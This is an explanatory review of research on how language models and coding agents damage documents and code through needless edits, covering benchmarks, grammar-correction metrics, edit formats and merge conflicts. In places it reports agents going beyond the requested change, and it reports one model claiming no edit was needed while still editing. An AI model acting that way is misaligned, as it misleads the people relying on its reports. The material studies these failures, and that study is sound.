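*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests models without an answer key by asking for an edit and then for its reverse. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no record of the first, it merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage.

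Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation, crystallography and Python code. The documents are real and are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Each set also includes related files that the model doesn't need. The researchers put 19 models through ten round trips per set, or 20 edits, with each edit starting from the previous edit's output.

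For each field, a program extracts the content of both versions and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. If the steps and tips are intact but the ingredients score 0.75, the recipe scores 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.9. Reordering the ingredients or writing 0.2 kg for 200 g doesn't lower the score, so these scores mostly don't reflect needless formatting changes.

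### How much the models lost

After 20 edits, the three strongest models had lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost 19%. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%. All of these models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

The losses depended heavily on the type of document. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code almost perfectly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. In *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, Danjou attributes the Python result to the automatic checks that programmers have built for code. Such checks may have helped during training, but they can't have caught errors in the main experiment because the models had no tools to run them. In a separate analysis,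 GPT-5.2 preserved repetitive, structured text better than natural prose.

Document length also mattered. In a test on five fields, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of documents about 1,000 tokens long and 60% of those about 10,000 tokens long.

Most of the damage came from a few bad edits. Critical failures, which Laban and colleagues define as round trips that lower the score by at least ten points, account for at least 80% of each model's total loss. GPT-5.4 had at least one in 55% of its runs. A user could therefore see several clean edits in a row, start to trust the model, and then lose a large part of the file in one step.

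The kind of damage also changes as models improve. To separate missing content from altered content, the researchers counted items such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after:

```
coverage   = items after / items before   (at most 1)
deletion   = 1 - coverage
corruption = coverage - score
```

Suppose a ledger has 100 entries before the edits and 95 after, and its score is 0.80. Deletion accounts for 0.05 of the loss and corruption for the other 0.15. By this count, deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The split is approximate, since a model that drops five entries and invents five others leaves the number of entries unchanged, so the whole loss counts as corruption. The shift from deletion to corruption makes damage harder to spot, because a wrong amount in a ledger of the right length is less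 obvious than a file that has shrunk by half.

Four GPT models finished about six points lower on average when they could read files, write files and run code than when they had no tools. With the tools, they mostly wrote out new files instead of changing the old ones with a short program, so the experiment is little evidence about agents that replace a few lines and leave the rest untouched.

### What a round trip can show about a single edit

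The 25% figure doesn't mean that a model ruins a quarter of a document each time it edits one. As Danjou points out, it measures cumulative drift. Even a low error rate adds up over many edits. If each edit preserves a share r of the content that is left, the share remaining after n edits is r^n:

- With a loss of 1% per edit, 0.99^20 = 0.82, so 18% is gone after 20 edits.
- With a loss of 1.4% per edit, 0.986^20 = 0.75, which matches the 25% average for the strongest models.
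- With a loss of 3% per edit, 0.97^20 = 0.54, so nearly half is gone.

The published curves don't follow this formula, though. The last column below assumes that every round trip does the same proportional damage as the first:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
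| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 |

All 19 models ended with more of the content intact than a constant rate of loss would predict. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in its first round trip, but under 1% of the remaining content in its tenth.

One likely reason scores fall more slowly than the first round trip would predict is that tasks repeat, since most sets have fewer than ten. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same task ten times, it finished at about 87%, compared with 67% when the tasks varied. Another likely reason is that some documents are much easier than others. If half the documents were never damaged and the other half lost 11.4% per round trip, the average after one round trip would still be 94.3%, but after ten it would be 65%, rather than the 55.6% expected if every document lost 5.7%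 each time. Early scores are therefore a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

A round trip also can't show which of its two edits caused the damage, or whether the first edit was done well. A model could make half of the requested changes, reverse them perfectly and get a perfect score. Laban and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check a sample of 12,409 steps, and it classified 16.7% of them as carrying out only part of the instruction.

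The tasks are also much larger than correcting a date, because the researchers chose edits that transform a document in depth, such as splitting, merging or converting it. Their study is good evidence that content gets lost when a model reworks a whole file, but weaker evidence about what happens to the rest of a plan when an agent changes one line. Models scored slightly worse on tasks that required splitting and merging than on those that involved manipulating short strings of text. This suggests that local edits are safer, but the correlations were tiny (below 0.1 in absolute value).

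In May 2026, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and said products can reduce the damage with verification and specialized tools. That is plausible, but the post gives no measurements of how much these measures help.

*WordEval* (2026) comes closer to testing a single edit. It gives agents controlled Word documents and scores whether they make the requested change and preserve the rest of the document's state. Many of the eight agent systems struggled even with individual operations, and the strongest did worse when coordinating several. The documents are synthetic, so the scores don't predict how often an agent would damage an ordinary report.

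Unwanted formatting changes can also be hard to see. *WordInferBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 screenshots of 280 pairs of Word documents and a checklist of 81 attributes that might differ. The differences it reported were generally real, but it found only about a third of all the differences. It usually noticed color and bold type and often missed line spacing, paragraph spacing and fonts. An agent that reads the file's underlying properties could do better.

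### Minimal and fluent corrections

Researchers who build programs to correct grammar have argued for years about how much of a writer's text to leave alone. In *minimal-edit* correction, the program fixes only clear errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation. In *fluency* correction, it may also rephrase a sentence to make it sound natural. Suppose a learner writes:

- **Original:** In my city there are many museum and I like to visit it.
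- **Minimal:** In my city there are many museums and I like to visit them.
- **Fluent:** My city has many museums, which I enjoy visiting.

The fluent version is arguably better English, but learners can't easily see from it what they got wrong. That is one reason teachers and makers of educational software prefer minimal corrections.

The standard tests for minimal correction compare a program's changes with those of human annotators. Precision is the share of the program's changes that match the annotators', and recall is the share of the annotators' changes that the program also made. The usual score, F0.5, gives more weight to precision:

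```
F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)
```

Suppose a text has ten errors. One program makes six changes, all correct, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6. Another fixes all ten errors but makes ten other changes too, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. On the F0.5 score, which weights precision more heavily than recall, the first program gets 0.88 and the second gets 0.56. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that precision gets more weight because a wrong correction is considered worse than a missed error.

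Language models tend to behave like the eager program. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) reports that models simply told to correct the grammar also swap in synonyms, polish the style and rephrase clauses that were already correct. The models can write good English and still get these low scores. Most of the changes in the fluent museum sentence would count as mistakes because the annotators kept the learner's wording, but the same sentence could score well on a fluency test.

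When Karpo and Chernodub told seven models to make minimal edits, the models made fewer needless changes but also left more real errors in place. The precision of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 45.3% to 56.4%, but its recall fell from 46.9% to 27.6%. Its F0.5 barely moved, from 45.6 to 46.7. Across all seven models, recall fell by 6 to 22 points.

Eight examples of good corrections restored some of the lost recall for six of the seven models. Adding a list of 25 permitted types of correction helped two of the three strongest models but not the others. Karpo and Chernodub unexpectedly found that models changed fewer words when they received several sentences at once. They hypothesize that a longer input spreads the model's attention more thinly.

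With a refined prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.32 on a standard test, just below the 78.70 scored by the best single model trained for the task. That model is a version of Gemma 2 whose training included a growing share of sentences that needed no correction. A strong general model can therefore follow the minimal-edit rule, at least for single sentences and with a carefully developed prompt.

Other researchers let the model over-correct and then discard the unneeded edits. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes having one model correct the same text several times and deciding each edit by majority vote. This should filter out unneeded edits that the model makes occasionally, but presumably not those it makes nearly every time. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025), researchers deliberately triggered over-correction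 to catch more errors. When they prompted three older OpenAI models to clean up the result, the overall scores fell.

### Changes of meaning and voice

A grammar test can show that a model changed too many words, but not whether the writer would still agree with the text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied the second question in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from a general revision to grammar corrections or minimal edits only.

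The study compared the versions using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The students' revisions shifted their essays' embeddings slightly, in various directions. The models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

In one essay, a student concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, dropped "perhaps", and added a condition about production costs. The new sentence is grammatical, but it reverses the student's comparison while keeping the conclusion that America isn't ready, so the argument no longer makes sense.

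The experiment probably exaggerates what happens when someone just asks for a proofread. The expert's comments could call for changes to content, so a model that received them along with an order to fix only the grammar had mixed instructions. A shift in embeddings can also reflect a change in style, not just meaning. The reversed comparison is still an error, but one example doesn't show how common such reversals are.

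Asking a model to preserve the writer's voice helps only partly. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories, using prompts that asked for a general improvement, a rewrite, or an improvement that kept the author's voice. The voice prompts made the changes smaller, but the stories still mostly shifted in the same direction. These prompts were good at stopping the models from adding flourishes, but less good at stopping them from removing contractions, first-person words and small grammatical words such as "the" and "of". An agent told to keep the press officer's voice might therefore add no adjectives to her section of the museum's plan, but still turn "we'll" into "the museum will".

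## Why do models change more than they need to?

Researchers have proposed several causes of over-editing, and some have much better evidence than others. Suppose an agent is asked to correct one date in a museum press officer's section and also changes her "we'll" to "the museum will". It may have had to retype the whole section to correct the date. It may also have read the request for a correction as a request for better prose, or learned in training to make such changes.

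### Retyping text that should stay the same

A language model produces text, which the harness has to turn into a changed file. The simplest way is for the model to write out the whole new version and the harness to save it over the old one. To change the museum's launch date this way, the model has to reproduce every other word of the plan, and any word it copies incorrectly becomes an unintended edit.

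With search-and-replace, the model quotes a passage and gives its replacement:

```
find:    launches on 3 March
replace: launches on 10 March
```

The harness finds the quoted words in the file and replaces them. The quotation has to be unique, so "3 March" alone wouldn't work because it also appears under Staffing. The model never writes the rest of the paragraph, so it can't drop the word "main" by accident.

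A diff can instead locate the change by line number:

```
@@ -2 +2 @@
-The audio guide launches on 3 March. Staff hand out
+The audio guide launches on 10 March. Staff hand out
```

The top line means the change replaces line 2. If the model miscounts and writes 3, a strict tool rejects the edit because the old text doesn't match, while a lenient one overwrites the line about the entrance.

Copying is riskier in long files. Suppose a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.9999, and its errors are independent. It would reproduce a 100-token function perfectly 99% of the time, but a 10,000-token file only 37% of the time.

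Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, compared these formats by training copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to use each one. The scores are averages over four sets of Python editing tasks:

| Format | What the model writes | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | Every line | 57.1% |
| Diff with line numbers | The changed lines, three lines on either side, and their position | 33.2% |
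| Diff located by quoted text | The same lines without their position | 54.4% |
| Function replacement | Each function that contains a change | 57.3% |

The model often got the line numbers wrong, and the researchers' tool applied the edits anyway, which damaged the code. Quoted text worked much better, although the model sometimes quoted too little to identify one place in the file. Cheng and colleagues think writing disconnected fragments is unnatural for models because they were trained mostly on complete code. That would explain why the most accurate format in the table was replacing whole functions, which makes the model retype a function to change one line of it.

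The study measured accuracy, speed and cost. It didn't count unrequested changes. Cheng and colleagues mention that writing out whole programs increases the risk of unintended changes, but they cite other work for this and don't test it.

Other results suggest that the format isn't the main cause, at least for code. Claude Opus 4.6 made small edits in the short-function study even though it had to write out whole functions. The agents in Goel and colleagues' study could replace passages or apply patches but still wrote unneeded code. The format probably matters more for long documents, where a model has much more text to copy and no tests to catch mistakes. To measure its effect, researchers would have to give one model the same edits in several formats and count the unrequested changes.

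### Reading a small repair as a request for robust code

Careless copying doesn't explain 60 new lines of input checks. Zhu and colleagues think that models behave as if someone had asked them to deliver robust code, when the task was to restore the original. To see what the models were adding, they examined all 530 passing repairs with an excess distance of at least 0.5, which came from five leading models. GPT-5.5 drew up a set of categories and then labeled each repair without seeing which model had written it. A repair could have several labels:

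| What the repair did | Share of the 530 repairs |
|---|---|
| Added broad checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Rewrote how the data flows through the function | 63.2% |
| Changed the outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Added features, such as extra plotting | 23.6% |
| Added backup resources or built-in data | 3.2% |

In one case, a function's check for numeric data needed correcting. GPT-5.5 also made the function read JSON, a common data format, and added several error checks and new chart labels. In another, GPT-5.5 repaired a program that recorded processor use. The original wrote one record per line, and the new version collected the records and wrote them as a single list. The tests passed, but any other program that read the file line by line would probably stop working.

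The categories seem sound. Five models independently labeled a sample of 500 repairs and agreed well on four of the five categories, but only moderately on changed outputs. Across all passing repairs, fewer than 2% of those no larger than the known repair received any label. But the exact shares depend on which models wrote the repairs. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530. Without those, the share with added checks falls to 53.0%, and rewritten data flow becomes the most common category at 69.7%.

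These labels describe what the models did, but a model could add checks for many reasons. Better evidence for the framing explanation is that asking models to keep the original code cut the average excess by a third, to 0.131. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so how a model reads the request must account for some of the over-editing.

The two thirds that remained are harder to explain. The prompt may still have encouraged additions, because it called the model a Python expert and told it to work out the function's requirements from the documentation. The model could then add behavior that the documentation describes but the tests don't cover.

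Some faults also seem to lead to larger rewrites. Of the six fault types the researchers highlight, errors in a slice (an expression such as `x[a:b]` that selects part of a list) had the highest average excess, 0.353, followed by errors in list positions (0.244) and sort order (0.239). Models also repaired slice errors most often, 87.4% of the time, so difficulty doesn't explain the large edits. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model treats a one-token slip as a sign that the function lacks safety checks. That fits the checks that models add, but the researchers didn't test it.

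More reasoning doesn't reliably correct the misreading. With reasoning switched on, the average excess fell from 0.15 to 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 0.33 to 0.39 for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.5 it stayed at 0.30, while added complexity rose from 0.79 to 1.02. A model could use the extra reasoning to find the smallest repair or to think of more cases to guard against. Larger models don't consistently make smaller edits either, which suggests that over-editing isn't mainly caused by a lack of skill.

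### Extra code that arrives with the fix

An agent looking for a bug often adds print statements, scratch files and trial changes, and it could leave them in by mistake. Goel and colleagues considered this a likely source of unneeded code. Before the main experiments, they registered a prediction that at least 40% of the unneeded pieces would come from debugging steps. If the share was below 15%, they planned to look for causes in training instead.

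They replayed each agent's edits in order and recorded which step last wrote each piece of the final patch. A language model then labeled the purpose of that step, such as reproducing the fault or applying the fix. The debugging share was 25.7%, between the two thresholds, but 4,676 of the 4,898 pieces from debugging steps were tests, which the agents had written before the fix. Of the 3,987 unneeded pieces of code, 83% came from steps that applied the fix, 11% from later revisions, and only 3.9% (154) from debugging steps.

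The conclusion that leftovers hardly matter therefore depends on excluding the tests, a change from the registered plan. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this. The change seems reasonable, since a test that an agent writes on purpose is different from a print statement it forgot to remove.

The method has two other weaknesses. If an agent wrote a piece while debugging and changed it while fixing, the whole piece counts as part of the fix. The labels also come from a model, and no person has checked them. A second model agreed with 84.4% of the labels in a sample of 10,000 steps. Where the two disagreed, the second model's most common correction would have made the debugging share even smaller.

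Agents add most of the surplus before their own tests first pass. Goel and colleagues rolled 3,031 patches back to the moment those tests first passed. The patches had 7,269 pieces of code then and 7,419 at the end.

This fits the framing explanation. The labeling rules reserved "fix" for changes that the agent treated as part of its intended solution, so most of the surplus was code the agent meant to deliver. The `parse_date` example is slightly misleading here, because the agent in it adds the type guard and the debugging line while investigating the fault. Goel and colleagues note that surplus code in real patches is more like the example's renamed variable, which the agent changes while refining its fix.

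### Requests that never say when to stop

A request to clean up a file has no obvious end, unlike a request to fix one date. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such open-ended requests. They gave Codex and Claude Code 50 short Java files with standard algorithms and ten larger programs from highly graded student coursework. A second model played a developer who asked for more refactoring ten times in a row, without naming a file, a problem or a reason.

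The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the short files, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to edit after about three turns on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after about five, while the GPT models usually kept editing to the end or close to it. The number of lines changed before an agent first stopped ranged from 8 times the length of the original file (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 31 times (GPT-5.4).

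Those multiples are large partly because the files are short (the shortest is 13 lines) and partly because each multiple is a total over as many as ten rounds of editing. GPT-5.4 changed about three times the original length per round. On the coursework, which was 1,395 to 2,065 lines long, the totals were only 0.47 to 0.88 times the original length.

Complexity and other signs of poor quality fell sharply after the first round of editing, so one cleanup was probably worthwhile even though the researchers had chosen the code for being clean. After that, those measures barely improved, while the links between parts of the code kept increasing. Agents also reversed their own work. In each short file, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 elements that it had added in an earlier round.

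An agent that stopped editing could start again later. After its first refusal, Claude Opus 4.8 went on to make changes totalling 6.7 times the original length of the short files, the most of any model. Jiang and colleagues also report that on the coursework it edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no change was needed. That figure is less certain because they found these statements by searching for key phrases, and they tuned the search by treating a match in any turn with an edit as a false alarm. They then counted the same turns as contradictions, so some of these may be false alarms too.

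The experiment shows that agents rarely set a limit when the user doesn't. It is weaker evidence of over-editing, because the user asked for every round of changes, and refusing a direct request can also be unhelpful. The researchers describe their simulated developer as semi-adversarial. When they replaced it with one that gave concrete directions, as an experienced programmer might, the agents changed even more before stopping. The repetition of the requests may therefore matter more than their vagueness.

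### Code in an unfamiliar style

Programmers sometimes rewrite a colleague's code into their own style while fixing it, and models may do the same. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models write their own versions of functions from open-source projects in Rust, a programming language. The models worked from a description and weren't given the original code, though they got some indirect help from it when their first attempt failed. Each model then made the same requested change to its own version and to the other models' versions.

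The researchers removed comments and standardized the formatting before measuring each edit. They scored it from 0, for the smallest of the five models' edits on that task, to 1, for the largest. Here are the average scores for two of the models:

| Author of the code | Edits by Qwen3.5 35B | Edits by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.38 | 0.29 |
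| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Three of the four open models in the study, Qwen, GPT-OSS and Olmo3.1, made their smallest edits to their own code. Across all four, edits to another model's code were larger than edits to their own in 14 of 16 comparisons, and seven of those differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only commercial model, didn't follow this pattern. In one example, Olmo3 7B had to change a function that Qwen had written and also renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td`, which is hard to explain except as a style preference.

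The effect is modest, and the design doesn't rule out other explanations. A model's code had to pass the tests before it was edited, so each model's code covers a different set of tasks, with 603 for Qwen but only 79 for Olmo3 7B. A model editing its own code was therefore working mostly on functions it could already write. Scoring each task separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The scores also include edits that failed the tests.

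Zhong and colleagues didn't test models on human-written code or on ordinary documents. If the effect extends to prose, it would help explain why a model asked for a small correction also removes a writer's contractions.

### What training rewards

Output format and prompt wording don't easily explain why some models make larger edits than others. GPT-5.5 made much larger edits than Claude Opus 4.7 to the same short functions, with the same prompts and output format. The gap must come from how the two companies built and trained their models, which leaves many possible causes.

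One hypothesis is that models make unneeded changes because they are trained with rewards that count only passing tests. Under such a reward, adding an unneeded check doesn't lower the model's reward, and occasionally it might help pass a test that the model can't see. Over many training tasks, this could teach a model to add checks everywhere. Models that solve more of DeepSWE's long tasks also leave more unneeded code, which is consistent with this hypothesis but has other possible explanations.

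Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing the hypothesis. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to repair damaged functions. A copy rewarded only for passing the tests ended with an average excess of 0.189. Another copy, which was also penalized for larger edits, ended at 0.050 and solved slightly more tasks (78.2% against 73.5%). Rewarding only test results therefore leaves large edits that a different reward can remove.

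That doesn't show that the first reward caused the large edits. The researchers give no score for the untrained model in this comparison, so its excess might have been higher, lower or about the same. In a version of the experiment with a single fault in each program, the untrained model had an excess of 0.089, but the researchers didn't try the test-only reward there. Measuring one model before and after test-only training would show whether that training increases the model's excess.

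A second hypothesis is that models learn to make extra changes because people approve of them. Companies often train models on people's judgments of which answer is better, and Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that these judgments can reward a model for agreeing with the user. They argue that agents keep refactoring for the same reason. This is conjecture about file edits, because their experiment didn't compare models trained with and without such judgments. People may also prefer answers that look thorough, which could teach models to add checks and features. But a programmer who had to read the whole diff might prefer a shorter one, and none of these studies measured which kind of patch people favor.

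Models could also learn to over-edit by imitating the code in recorded agent sessions or code written by people, which also often goes beyond what the tests need. Goel and colleagues recommend removing unneeded code from the sessions that developers use as training examples. But they base this on when agents write surplus code, and they haven't trained a model on the cleaned-up sessions to see whether it edits less.

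## What goes wrong when an agent rewrites a file that other people are editing?

Needless changes do the most harm in a file that someone else is editing at the same time. If the agent and a colleague work on separate copies, software has to combine them, and every extra line the agent changed is another place where the copies can conflict. If the agent saves directly over the shared file, it can erase the colleague's work without warning.

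### Three-way merging, step by step

Suppose the museum keeps the settings for its headsets in a ten-line file. Each line starts with two spaces, and the numbers on the left aren't part of the file:

```
 1 |  language = English
 2 |  volume = 6
 3 |  brightness = 4
 4 |  sleep_after = 5
 5 |  subtitles = off
 6 |  show_map = on
 7 |  ask_rating = on
 8 |  first_stop = 1
 9 |  last_stop = 42
10 |  exit_message = Thank you
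```

The headsets switch off too soon, so the volunteer coordinator changes line 4 from 5 minutes to 10. The tour has 24 stops, so an agent corrects line 9 in its own copy. Git, the program that most software teams use to track versions, combines the two copies with a three-way merge:

1. It finds the *base*, the latest version that both copies started from.
2. It compares the coordinator's copy with the base. Only line 4 differs.
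3. It compares the agent's copy with the base. Only line 9 differs.
4. It keeps the lines that neither of them changed, and takes each changed line from the copy that changed it.

The merged file has both corrections. Without the base, Git could detect that line 4 differs between the copies but could not determine which value is new.

Now suppose the agent also indents every line by four spaces instead of two. In step 3, all ten lines differ from the base, so the agent's changes overlap with the coordinator's on line 4. Git reports a merge conflict and writes both versions into the file, one above the other (shortened here):

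```
<<<<<<< coordinator
  language = English
  ...
  sleep_after = 10
  ...
  last_stop = 42
  exit_message = Thank you
=======
    language = English
    ...
    sleep_after = 5
    ...
    last_stop = 24
    exit_message = Thank you
>>>>>>> agent
```

The two corrections are still compatible, but resolving the conflict by keeping the top half brings back the wrong last stop, and keeping the bottom half undoes the longer delay. To keep both corrections, someone has to find the two values that matter among 20 lines. *Spork* (2022), which presents a merge tool for Java programs, gives a typical example of a needless conflict, in which one copy has new indentation and the other has a code change.

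Formatting differences can block a merge. In *RSE of a Quantum Transport Code and its Effects* (2026), scientific programmers describe working for several months on a separate copy of the program DFTB+. When they tried to merge it back, the merge failed because the formatting of the two copies had become too different.

### Lost updates

A merge conflict is at least visible. An agent that saves a whole file can do worse damage in three steps:

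1. At 10:00, the agent reads the museum's plan.
2. At 10:01, the press officer adds "The invitations went out this morning" and saves.
3. At 10:02, the agent corrects the launch date in the copy it read at 10:00 and saves that copy over the file.

An agent that rewrites a whole file can erase edits made since it read the file. For example, if a press officer adds a sentence while the agent is correcting the launch date in an older copy, saving that copy fixes the date but deletes the sentence. Database researchers call this a *lost update*. No conflict is reported because nothing compared the two versions.

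Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, produced lost updates with Letta, a system that lets several agents share a block of text as memory. Khan asked four agents at the same time to read a shared plan and add their next step. Over six rounds they made 24 additions, and 18 disappeared without an error, which is what one would expect if only the last save in each round survived. The loss rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the test made the agents write at the same moment. Letta's documentation warns of the problem and advises giving each agent its own section.

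Khan also reproduced a lost update from a bug report. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, a to-do list was visible while the agents worked and vanished when they finished. A later step had sent an update with an empty value for the list, and the software replaced the list with that empty value.

When one agent's file overwrites another's, the lost work can cancel out the benefit of a second agent. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) had pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents build a financial ledger in separate folders. They then combined the folders, keeping the later version of any file that both agents had written. The results averaged 0.456 out of 1, compared with 0.544 for a single agent. Cho and Lee attribute the lower score to the second agent's main server file, which silently replaced the first's. A language model did the scoring, and the agents were writing a new program,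 so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to small edits.

### Why a targeted replacement is safer

An agent that quotes the text it wants to replace is much less likely to cause a lost update. The harness looks for "launches on 3 March" in the file as it stands at 10:02 and replaces only those words, so the press officer's new sentence stays. If someone has meanwhile changed the launch date to 12 March, the harness can't find the quoted words, so it reports an error and leaves the file unchanged. The agent then has to read the plan again.

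This works only if the harness reads the current file and saves the result before anyone else can save. A harness that makes the replacement in an old copy and then saves the whole copy will still overwrite any changes others have saved since that copy was read.

The check also covers only the quoted words. At 10:00, nothing in the plan showed that the invitations had gone out. If the agent decides to move them too, it can replace "17 February" with "24 February" at 10:02, because "17 February" is still there. The plan will then contradict the sentence the press officer has just added.

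*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a similar failure on a live group of servers. One agent was replacing a faulty version of some software wherever it was running. Before the first agent reached one service, a second agent copied that service's version to prepare a trial release. Both agents reported success and neither had overwritten the other's work, but the trial release was set to run the faulty version. The first agent listed the trial release in its final check but decided it was outside the task. An agent that keeps strictly to its request can easily make that choice.

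### Documents that several people edit live

Colleagues can type in an online document at the same time without merging copies by hand. The editing software sends each person's changes to everyone else as they happen, usually by one of two methods.

With *operational transformation*, each change is an instruction with a position, and the software adjusts the position for changes that arrived first. In "launches on 3 March", the 3 is the 13th character. If the agent replaces it with "10" while the press officer inserts "officially " at the start, the software applies the agent's change to the 24th character, because her insertion is 11 characters long. The result is "officially launches on 10 March".

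A *conflict-free replicated data type* (CRDT) instead gives every character a permanent identity. An instruction to delete a particular 3 then works even if that 3 has moved, and everyone's copy ends up the same.

Both methods handle small edits well. Replacing all the text is different, because it deletes every character the agent has read and inserts a new set, even if most of the words are the same. What a colleague does in the same moment can then go wrong in several ways, though the details depend on the editor:

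| What the colleague does | What the document contains afterwards |
|---|---|
| Adds a sentence in the middle | The sentence, stranded before or after the new text |
| Deletes the word "main" | The word "main" again, because the agent's copy has it |
| Has an agent that also replaces all the text | Two complete copies, one after the other |

Comments can also lose their place because the characters they were attached to no longer exist. A harness can prevent much of this by comparing the old and new text and sending only the differences. This helps when the agent retyped the plan word for word, but not when it changed the wording.

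Even when no text is lost, the result may make no sense. Cho and Lee point out that if two agents insert incompatible definitions of the same function, a CRDT keeps both and the program breaks. They also estimate how often agents will choose the same file. If N agents each pick one of K files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one is:

```
p = 1 - (1 - 1/K) × (1 - 2/K) × ... × (1 - (N - 1)/K)
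```

If each agent picks one of five files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20% for two agents and 52% for three. In practice it is probably higher, because agents on the same project tend to need the same files. Cho and Lee therefore let an agent reserve a file before writing to it. The software rejects a second reservation for the same file, but an agent can still write to a file without reserving it.

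Another approach is to keep agents from changing the text directly. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, 2025) presents an editor in which agents reply in comments, which 14 teams used for a week. A comment can't overwrite a colleague's sentence, but someone still has to make the suggested change.

### Where formatting churn comes from

Re-indenting is one of several ways in which a small correction can turn into a large diff:

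| Source of churn | What happens | Lines it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic formatter | A tool restyles the whole file when the agent saves it | Any line that wasn't in the tool's style |
| Line endings | Windows and Unix mark the end of a line differently | Every line |
| Import order | A tool sorts the list of libraries that a program uses | The top of the file |
| Quotation marks | `'open'` becomes `"open"` | Every line with quoted text |
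| Reflowed paragraph | One added word pushes others onto the next line | The rest of the paragraph |

Sorting the imports can conflict with other people's edits even though it affects only a few lines. Many patches touch those lines, since a new feature often needs another library.

Churn can also come from software other than the model. Hrubec and Cito (2026), in *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification*, tried to make a repair agent cheaper by shortening the code it reads. Their program removed spaces, comments and blank lines, among other things, before the model received the files. With GPT-5-mini, this cut the input by 42%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 50% to 38%.

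It also changed the diffs. The model wrote its replacement in the same compressed style, and the program put that text into the original file. In one case, the only change needed was to add a name to a list of imports. With a shorter list and made-up names, the diff looked like this:

```
-from .util import split, join
+from.util import split,join,clean
```

Hrubec and Cito had also shortened some variable names, and they restored them because the tests would have failed otherwise. Missing spaces cause no failures, so they left the spacing as the model wrote it. They suggest running a formatter afterwards or recording each change so that the program can reverse it. They don't report how many patches had this problem.

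### Line history and open pull requests

Git's *blame* view shows the last commit (saved set of changes) that altered each line of a file. Programmers use it to find out why a line is the way it is, such as why the headsets have a volume of 6. After a one-line fix to the last stop, blame still shows the commit that set the volume for line 2, perhaps with a note about complaints from visitors. After the re-indenting, it shows a commit called "Correct last stop" for all ten lines. The programmer then has to look further back to find the explanation, and every later reformatting adds another step.

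The churn also affects work that colleagues have already finished. Suppose five open pull requests each change one of the first seven lines of the settings file. If the agent changes only line 9, it conflicts with none of them. If its re-indented version is merged first, all five conflict with the main copy, and five other people have to redo part of their work. Reviewers also have to spend time reading the larger diff.

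### How often agents' pull requests conflict

In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) took GitHub pull requests by five coding agents and used Git to try merging each one into its project. Of the 107,026 they could test, 27.7% had conflicts, typically in two files.

Small pull requests conflicted much less often. Ogenrwot and Businge sorted the pull requests into ten groups by the number of lines added and deleted:

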